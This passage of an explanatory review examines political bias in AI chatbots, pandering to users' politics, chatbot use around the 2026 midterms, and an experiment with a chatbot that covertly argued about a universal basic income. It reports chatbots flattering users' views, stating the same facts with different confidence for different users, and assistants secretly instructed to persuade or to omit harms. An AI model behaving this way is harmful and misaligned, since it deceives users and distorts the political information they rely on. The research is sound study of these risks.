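The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as represented if any of the eight represented it raised the score only to 0.69. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48, and all but DeepSeek V3 did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question (0.52). It seems odd that models so often failed to satisfy even the largest group. This may be partly because people who share a view disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes an average rating of 4 hard to reach in a large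 group.

Seven of the models and 15 of the questions also appeared in the slant study, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare the two measures. Models with better coverage tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out most of what people think. Their reasoning is sound, but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

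Coverage tests have a weakness too, because they don't penalize an answer for adding more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can seem more pluralistic just by generating more perspectives, including ones that nobody supports. The result also depends on who supplied the viewpoints, so putting sixty questions to an American sample will not reveal what a model leaves out for Indian or Nigerian users.

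Some omissions don't show up on a left–right scale. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) surveyed 1,125 people about how relevant religion was to everyday ethical questions and found that models' answers generally left religion out where people expected it. A reader who would take a family dispute to a priest may find such an answer incomplete, even though neither political party would call it biased. The final test kept only the 150 questions on which people and models differed most, so it can't show how common these omissions are.

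### Equal approval from both sides

The third standard began with *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, in which Stray (2025) proposed maximum equal approval. Under this definition, a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their perspective, with the same share approving on both sides. Stray rejected two simpler standards because a chatbot required to leave everyone's beliefs unchanged would need to lie, or hide any fact that might change someone's mind, and one required only to be accurate could still mislead people through its choice of facts.

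Stray and colleagues later put the idea into a formula. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of an answer y, each between 0 and 1. An answer belongs to a set called the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The maximum equal approval answer, y*, is then

y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, over all answers y in P

where "arg min" means the answer that makes the gap between the two sides smallest. The rule first discards any answer that another one beats, and then picks the most evenly approved of the rest.

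Suppose someone asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and a model could give three answers.

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the charge | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gives the case for each side | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Supporters and opponents rate the refusal equally, but both groups prefer the two-sided answer, so the refusal is not on the frontier. The other two answers are on it, because supporters like one best and opponents like the other best. Of these two, the two-sided answer wins because it has the smaller gap between the groups' ratings. A rule based only on that gap would have rewarded the model for refusing.

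Researchers can test only a few answers, so the winner is only the best of those they tried. Someone might write a fourth that scores 0.75 with both sides. The rule also strongly favors equal approval from the two sides. If another answer scored 0.90 with supporters and 0.65 with opponents, the rule would still choose the two-sided answer, although switching would raise supporters' approval by 0.20 and lower opponents' by only 0.01. Stray and colleagues accept that other ways of balancing the sides may sometimes be better.

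To test the idea, they chose 20 American controversies that depend on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged for or against a policy. Five models gave their default responses. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced response, which had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

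The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans, who each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each. Participants did not know which model had written an answer or how the researchers had prompted the model. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

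| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the maximum equal approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
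| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

For four of the five models, liberals approved of the default responses more than conservatives did, and GPT-5.4 had the widest gap. Conservative approval rose from 0.60 for GPT-5.4's default responses to 0.68 for its balanced ones, while liberal approval fell only from 0.72 to 0.69.

On average, Grok's default responses did about equally well with liberals and conservatives, but the results varied widely by issue. Liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did on abortion and affirmative action, and the reverse was true on deportation and taxing the wealthy. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer was better for one side without being worse for the other.

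Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues call this a high rate of approval, but that description is generous. A score of 0.5 means that people neither agreed nor disagreed that they approved, and 0.75 means that they agreed, so the typical reader of a balanced response was mildly positive.

The more important result may be that people objected little to reading the other side's case. Their approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced response than for an answer that took their own side (0.68 versus 0.74 among conservatives, and 0.69 versus 0.75 among liberals). Fairness ratings were lower by 2% or less. The drop in approval was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some readers objected to the other side appearing at all, including an opponent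 of school vouchers who wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin".

Stray and colleagues infer that partisans might be willing to use a balanced chatbot. But their participants saw only one answer per issue and never had to choose between a balanced chatbot and a more agreeable one. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with an ally that agreed with them, so an agreeable assistant could be more appealing in everyday use.

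People also approved less of answers to politically charged questions than of answers to neutral ones on the same issue, especially when the answer was a model's default response. One question adapted from Reddit asked whether the reader didn't think dehumanizing language could do damage over time. A question like this already contains an argument, which the model has to accept, dispute or ignore. Tests that use neutral survey questions therefore probably make models look better than they would in ordinary use.

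The study also shows a weakness of measuring slant by party. Participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty had little connection to their position on the overall liberal–conservative scale, so a model could favour one side of such an issue without appearing to favour Democrats or Republicans.

### Answers that follow the user's politics

In the tests so far, the model had no information about the reader beyond the question, but in ordinary use it may have clues to the user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such clues shift a model's answers. Its test, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten models and ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia.

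In one part, the researchers asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for example "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. They counted a reversal when this change alone led a model to support the opposite side.

| Models | Multiple-choice answers reversed | Open-text answers reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
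| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The average for closed models mostly reflects GPT-6 Luna, which reversed its position in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. The open-text test is closer to how people use chatbots, but its results are harder to measure because other AI models had to judge which side each answer supported. For the open models, the reversal rate in that test ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

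On a five-point scale, changing a question's terms moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and changing the assumptions built into it moved them by 1.14. If someone mentions pressure on public services and then asks about immigration, a good answer should discuss public services, so some of the second shift is the model responding to what the user said. Contested terms also differ slightly in meaning, but a user's choice between "illegal" and "undocumented" should not determine whether a model supports a policy.

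Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also kept the question the same and varied the description of the user. The open models' answers differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points between users described as liberal and users described as conservative, compared with 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education made little difference, so these models were mostly responding to the user's stated politics rather than guessing it from demographics.

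A chatbot can also infer a user's politics from the conversation. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models pose as users with different political outlooks who never stated an ideology. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several rounds, and the chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged these users to act on them.

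ChatGPT can adapt to a user's politics even on questions that have no obvious connection to what the user said before. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, 2025) used its memory and its custom instructions, the settings where users describe themselves, to give it a Republican or a Democratic persona's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations. Answers to the Republican persona more often mentioned the economy and local issues, while answers to the Democratic persona more often mentioned democracy and global issues. The study used only two political personas and eight questions, so it cannot establish how often this happens.

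Such adaptation changes which side an answer favours and also narrows the range of views people see. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people make in open discussions, and reports that models cover fewer of those claims once the user reveals a belief. A chatbot that gives a stranger a balanced answer may therefore give a regular user a narrower one. If the chatbot has been agreeing with that user for months, they have more need to hear the other side's case.

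### Whether chatbots pull people toward the middle

Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 analysis in the Financial Times, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, seems to point the other way. It concluded that all the chatbots tested nudge people away from extreme positions. Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* quotes the historical argument behind the analysis. On this view, chatbots resemble television, which, like radio, gave elites and experts control over what the public heard, whereas the printing press and TikTok let in radical voices.

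Burn-Murdoch started from an existing dataset of tens of thousands of people's answers about policy and society, and tested over about a week how chatbots steer conversations on those subjects. The analysis did not measure whether talking with a chatbot changed those people's views, so the "nudge" is the direction of the chatbots' replies, not an observed change in opinion. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science.

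Part of the result follows almost automatically from the models' own political positions. A chatbot that gave everyone the same centre-left answer would point every hardliner, left or right, toward the middle. It would also point many moderates to the left, so some users would experience its answers as moderating and others would call them slanted. Burn-Murdoch reports this pattern of shifts, with three of the models nudging most people slightly to the left and Grok nudging them to the right.

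The more informative claim is that the pattern held when the chatbots knew the user's politics. This may be compatible with the evidence that chatbots adapt to users. Suppose a man's views on immigration score 90 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), and a chatbot's default answer scores 45. Once it learns his politics, its answer scores 60, which is 15 points closer to his view but still 30 points more moderate. An audit of pandering would measure the 15-point shift, and an analysis like Burn-Murdoch's would measure the 30-point gap.

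The man may become more moderate if he accepts some of the answer, or he may mainly notice that the chatbot half agrees with him and feel confirmed in his view. In the experiments that did measure people's views, models' default responses had small effects or none, so a single conversation is unlikely to moderate someone's views much. The effect of many conversations can't be inferred from the direction of a chatbot's replies.

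### Companies' scores for their own models

AI companies also test their models for bias and publish the results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test measures whether a model engages equally well with prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one would score poorly.

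A Washington Post test that included a slightly later Claude model had much less favorable results. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to leading models. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. According to AInauten's summary under the same title, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90%.

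The scores differ so much mainly because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's test measures how fairly a model treats people who bring a view of their own. A model can write equally good essays for and against rent control on request, and still give only one side when someone asks whether rent control is a good idea. The Washington Post tested that second situation, but limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two arguments. Gemini's results show that a model can fit both sides in, but the other models might have done so more often without the limit.

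MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative media watchdog, disputed the claim in OpenAI's evaluation that bias appears mainly in response to emotionally charged prompts. It had found what it considered bias in answers to plainly worded questions, including one that asked for a single word on which party was more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown. No one-word answer to that question could have been balanced, though the prompt does show which party a model names when it has to choose.

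Stray and colleagues criticize the tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for considering only the American liberal–conservative divide, leaving out human readers, and not properly defining words such as "balance" and "bias". They also call the methods opaque, which is less fair to Anthropic because it has published its method and dataset so that others can repeat the test. A remaining problem is that Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and then scores it on much the same quality. A high score shows that the training worked on prompts like those in the test, and outsiders are more likely to try other kinds.

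Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* (Free Systems) that without better measures, technology executives decide the political direction of their models by default. The White House has demanded AI free of ideological bias without explaining how to measure that bias. Metaxa and Engler (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace call for monitoring so that the public can understand how AI affects politics and have a say in it.

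### When to give both sides

All three standards depend on what readers think of an answer, and readers can be wrong about the facts. An answer with false balance, which treats a baseless claim as equal to a well-supported one, might please both sides and still leave people misinformed.

Stray and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions about values. They asked whether the government should tax carbon emissions, not whether the climate is changing. They also hypothesize that maximum equal approval will encourage accuracy, because readers will object to misleading arguments from the other side. This depends on readers noticing false claims, which people did poorly in the British comparison of AI with human persuaders.

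Deciding which positions an answer should include is also hard. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition that counts a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Under the second condition, a popular falsehood would count as reasonable. Stray and colleagues likewise suggest including positions according to how many people hold them. For example, if an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population would have its position included.

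They argue that answers should include widely held but mistaken views because excluded groups may turn against democratic politics, and because a belief with so many supporters is no longer a fringe idea that an answer could spread by mentioning it. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence. But treating people fairly does not require treating their factual claims as open questions. A chatbot can explain why many voters worry about noncitizens voting, in terms those voters would recognize, and also state that a particular story about it is false. A user who reads both the explanation and the correction understands the people on the other side better than one who reads only the correction.

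A model can also make the opposite mistake of presenting a dispute about values as settled. One participant in the approval study complained that Claude had called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". Some critics argue that equal treatment itself favors one side, because it preserves existing inequalities when one group has far more power. Stray and colleagues answer that their rule gives a minority the same weight as a majority, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

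Many political questions contain both a factual dispute and a conflict of values, and an answer can treat them separately. On a congestion charge, for example, the answer should report what happened to traffic in cities that introduced one, and give both sides on whether the charge is fair to drivers who have no other way to get to work. When the facts are uncertain, as with how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, the answer should give the range of credible estimates and explain why researchers disagree, without implying that every estimate is equally good.

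On this approach, a chatbot may adapt its examples and explanations to the user, but not the facts or how confident it is in them. The pandering audit found differing confidence in identical facts, which is therefore harder to defend than a lean on a question of values. A model may still lose approval by stating the evidence plainly. Hall suspects that readers will sometimes see bias in an answer that only gives the facts, and plans to test this with questions where the facts are clear.

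## Political persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

Tests of a model's answers show what users would read if they asked about politics. The effect of those answers on public opinion also depends on how often people ask and how they respond outside a study, when they choose the subject themselves.

### How often politics comes up

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a dataset that sorts a large sample of conversations with Claude by topic, month and American state. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis by Free Systems of the data for April and May 2026, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing.

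Most of these users got information. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

People asked more about politics when an election was near. In eight states that held primaries in May, politics' share of chatbot use rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that a primary raised the share by about 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation because only two of 210 topics rose more than politics did in those states relative to the others. The true effect may be larger, because people in the eight states were already searching Google for primary elections more than usual in April.

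Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures for 250,000 American conversations from one week in September. The last column of the table shows each share multiplied by the sample size.

| Subject of the conversation | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,400 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,300 |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |

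The two figures of about half a percent measure different things and match only by coincidence. The Economic Index classifies each conversation by its main subject and has separate topics for geopolitics, taxes and news, so a question about a foreign war might not count as politics. Anthropic's 0.51% covers only elections and voting, while its 5.75% covers anything that touches on public affairs, including schoolwork on public policy and help with government services. The larger figure therefore includes questions about how to apply for food assistance, which the people asking may not consider political.

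The relevant figure depends on the kind of influence. A chatbot that recommends the wrong party can mislead only the few people who ask for a recommendation, but a slant in how it describes wages, schools or immigration could affect anyone in the broadest group.

The September figures also come from an ordinary week. On Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections had grown about tenfold since September, while the share about other political subjects stayed at roughly 5%. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have less information,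 than in other contests. Campaigns also have their largest effects in ballot-measure contests, so people seem to ask for advice most often where it could make the most difference.

### Small shares and large numbers

A survey in February 2026 found that 24% of American adults used chatbots every day, 25% used them less often and 51% did not use them (Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026)). The United States has about 270 million adults, so roughly 65 million used them daily.

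If each of them had one conversation a day, and all chatbots got the same mix of questions as Claude did in September, Americans would have about 330,000 conversations a day about elections or voting and would ask for a voting recommendation about 6,500 times a day. At the Election Day rate, they would have more than three million conversations about the election in one day. These are rough illustrations, because most people use other chatbots and Claude's users ask mainly about work and study.

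At the same rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election only about once every 20 weeks. In practice, some people probably have several such conversations in one evening and most have none for months.

It is unclear whether people who ask chatbots about politics are easy to influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argues that they are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change. But people also tend to look up what they are unsure about. For example, a committed Democrat may be impossible to persuade on the presidency but not know which judge to vote for.

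Free Systems compares this to the long debate over Facebook, whose executives often said that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Critics argued that a small part of something billions of people use can still affect an election. The comparison is a reason to take half a percent seriously, but it isn't evidence that the conversations change anyone's vote.

### Voters who ask for help

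Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He told it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. On immigration, ChatGPT summarized the Republican senator's record but found little detailed material from her Democratic opponent, and it didn't fill the gap with the usual Democratic positions. Johnson still considers ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

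Chatbots often decline to choose a candidate, but users can get around this by rephrasing the question. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot, asked Claude whom to vote for and got no answer. She then asked for links to respected progressive groups and for help voting strategically against a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude suggested the incumbent, Karen Bass. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ChatGPT did not name one until he told it to go by the candidates' voting records, and then it named Brad Raffensperger.

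A question like Chris Johnson's might count as a request for information about where candidates stand, even though the answer can determine how someone votes. The 0.01% of conversations in which users ask for a recommendation may therefore leave out many others that lead to one.

Users in these reports were mostly pleased. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor of California, filled out his ballot with Claude in under half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. Rikki Powers of Baltimore cut his research from about 20 hours to one, and checked some of the links himself. But these impressions are weak evidence that the users were well informed. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, leaving the person more confident without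 having learned much.

Nobody knows how these people would have voted without a chatbot. To find out whether everyday use changes views, researchers would need to run an experiment in which people use an assistant for their own purposes and only some of the assistants try to persuade them.

### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran such an experiment in the summer of 2026 and reported it in November in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. About 4,400 enrolled, many of whom brought a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants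 to try the service on tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would be familiar with it before any persuasion began.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Stealth persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly argued against the person's view of a universal basic income | About autumn |
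| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the person's view of a universal basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because it should be an easy subject for covert persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, neither party is closely identified with it, and it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in promoting it as a response to job losses that AI may cause.

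The hidden part of the system prompt told the assistant that when a conversation already touched on a subject such as work, taxes or poverty, it could add one or two sentences for or against a basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the sentences fitted naturally. For example, someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get budgeting advice followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make periods without work easier to get through. During these eight weeks, every participant could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

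In the final survey, participants answered three questions about a basic income before and after the conversation listed in the last column of the table. The researchers used the answers from before the conversation to measure stealth persuasion and the answers from after it to measure overt persuasion.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
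| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The vote is hypothetical, with Velez and colleagues counting everyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" and everyone else as a "no". The one-point shift from stealth persuasion could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. Even the effect of 0.034 standard deviations is only just distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

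### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Zaller argues that a message has to reach people before they can accept it, and the message about a basic income often didn't. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see a basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave participants in all three groups an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, which raised the figure to 60% by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching as many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

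Overall, the assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. It would have had even fewer chances to bring up a more familiar political subject. On this service, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. Roughly 0.7% were about the coming midterm elections, similar to the share Anthropic found for elections on Claude.

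Some mentions also failed to argue the assigned side. The share of people who had at least one conversation that did argue it was 51 percentage points higher in the stealth group than in the other groups. If the hidden arguments affected only these people, they must account for the whole average shift, and their own shift must be about twice as large:

effect on the people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

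This is still only a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation, so low exposure isn't the whole explanation. The hidden arguments were also short, which left little room for the facts that seem to make openly persuasive chatbots effective. When the assistant brought up a basic income, the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an overt conversation.

Part of the difference also comes from timing. People in the overt group answered moments after seeing the argument, while people in the stealth group might have last seen one weeks earlier. Among those who had raised a suitable subject within 24 hours of the final survey, stealth persuasion had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.14 after adjusting for those it never reached. That is two-fifths of the overt effect. These people weren't a random sample, since they had chosen to discuss money or work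 that day, but the result suggests that brief hidden arguments have some effect, which soon fades.

The overt effect would probably have faded too. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. In the British experiments with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the overt conversation would have left an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations, which is roughly four times the stealth effect instead of ten.

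### Whether more exposure would have helped

A company could try to make up for weak arguments by repeating them. To see whether repetition worked, the researchers estimated how often each person's conversations from before the experiment would have given the persuasive assistant a chance to make an argument. This is better than comparing people by how many arguments they actually saw, because someone who starts asking about unemployment in September may be changing their views for other reasons.

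In the stealth group, the third of participants with the most expected openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, while the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. The effect on views was no larger among those with the most openings. Velez and colleagues take this as evidence that the message did little to persuade even the people who received it.

The comparison can't show that repetition has no effect, however, because the study was too small to detect the likely difference. The stealth group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, and their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. If every conversation had counted equally, the most exposed third would have moved by about 0.05 and the least exposed by about 0.02, a gap of 0.03 that is well within the study's margin of error. Even the most exposed people had fewer than two persuasive conversations on average, so the experiment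 is weak evidence about the effect of an assistant that argues its case every day.

### A hidden slant that did change views

The same researchers also used hidden instructions in their earlier test about social media. They told the slanted assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health, to leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and to steer web searches toward favourable evidence.

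The initial effect of 0.17 standard deviations faded in later surveys. It fell to 0.10 at three weeks and was between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

The slant mostly affected what people believed about harm. Eight weeks later, people who had used the slanted assistant were still less likely to endorse the survey statement that scientists agree social media is harmful for mental health. The assistant had made the evidence about social media seem more favourable, and some of its effect on their beliefs about that evidence lasted longer than its effect on their overall opinion of social media.

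Velez and colleagues treat this test as closer to overt persuasion, because they chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. But the assistant hid its aim, as it did in the main experiment. The difference between the two results suggests that the main obstacle to hidden persuasion is getting people to devote a conversation to the right subject. A voter who asks about a ballot measure raises the subject without being paid, so a company with a stake in the measure wouldn't need to wait for the subject to come up.

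The comparison is limited because the subjects differed and the researchers did not register their analysis plan for the social media test in advance.

### What users noticed

Although the assistant was restrained, some participants seem to have sensed what it was doing. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher on bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each.

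Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost because it can drive users away. The evidence for this is weak. Each difference is at most about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The stealth group trusted the service as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. Participants earned money for using it, so the experiment can't show whether paying customers would have left. They also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

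Overt persuasion was far more noticeable. The openly persuasive chatbot still changed participants' views, even though they rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than the control group rated the chatbot that discussed autumn. An assistant that argued this openly in everyday use might change many minds at first, but its users would know it was trying to persuade them and could stop using it.

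### Whether survey experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracy, because those experiments guarantee a persuasive conversation that would seldom happen otherwise. The 10-point gaps that Lin and colleagues found in Canada and Poland would certainly be too high as a forecast for the whole electorate.

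The survey results can still help estimate the effect if more people had such conversations. In the basic income experiment, stealth persuasion moved the hypothetical vote by one point across the whole group, and an overt conversation moved it by 21 points. One overt conversation with about one user in 20 would produce the same average shift as eight weeks of hidden arguments to everyone. Few people would choose to talk to a chatbot that argues with them about a basic income, but around an election, one in 20 could plausibly ask about a measure on their ballot.

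Several features of the study made hidden persuasion easier than usual. The researchers picked a subject on which views should be easy to change, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added prompts about the economy. If the subject had been abortion or a presidential race, the assistant would have had fewer chances to persuade people, and their views would have been harder to change.

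Other features of the study also made persuasion harder. The researchers kept the hidden instruction mild to avoid making users suspicious, though a bolder company might take that risk. They also used ordinary models, without the extra training that made chatbots more persuasive in the British experiments. These models could still persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, an open conversation about a basic income moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which it offered as an alternative.

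Restricting the assistant to one policy probably matters more than either of these. A company that wanted to help one party could slant answers on wages, crime, schools and health care, which would affect far more conversations than bringing up a basic income when the topic allows. The researchers expect that outsiders would notice this broader slant more easily because it would appear in many answers. They didn't test how much it would change views.

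The sample also differed from the electorate. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and participants were more likely to be Democrats and voted more regularly than the average registered voter in these states. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but people less interested in politics might respond differently.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the fear that a company could shift opinion substantially by slipping occasional remarks into conversations about other things. It is much weaker evidence about how slanted answers affect users who raise political questions themselves, because such conversations had little chance to occur in the main experiment.

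### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

Researchers can also look for changes in public behaviour after a chatbot becomes available. This has the advantage that nobody pays the participants or chooses their topics, but many other things change at the same time.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people from the three months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and from the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with speeches in Congress, where Republicans prefer to say "death tax", for example, and Democrats say "estate tax".

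They report that after the release, liberal-leaning commenters became more liberal and conservative-leaning commenters more conservative, compared with the change over the same months a year earlier. The shift was only about 0.003 on the slant scale, but because most comments score close to zero, it was enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became less hostile.

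Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy. They used software that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, and found that replies classified as ChatGPT's tended to share the slant of the post they answered. A liberal who uses ChatGPT to answer a liberal post would then get a more liberal comment than they would have written alone.

The numbers allow a different explanation. The estimates imply the following average slants, relative to autumn 2021, with positive numbers meaning more conservative.

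| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023, after ChatGPT's release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Neither liberal-leaning nor conservative-leaning authors changed their slant much when ChatGPT arrived. The liberal-leaning group went from +0.0043 to +0.0042, and the conservative-leaning group from −0.0020 to −0.0023. The reported polarization comes almost entirely from a comparison with the year before, when both groups moved toward the centre. This comparison relies on the assumption that both groups would have made the same move again in the winter of 2022 without ChatGPT.

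That assumption is doubtful because the researchers labelled commenters as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning using comments from June to November 2021, which includes the first period in the table. Someone with moderate views who happened to write "estate tax" a few times that autumn would count as liberal-leaning. Her later comments would look more moderate, although her views hadn't changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make both groups drift toward the centre after the labelling period ended. When the researchers subtracted that drift from the following year's figures, it would look like polarization.

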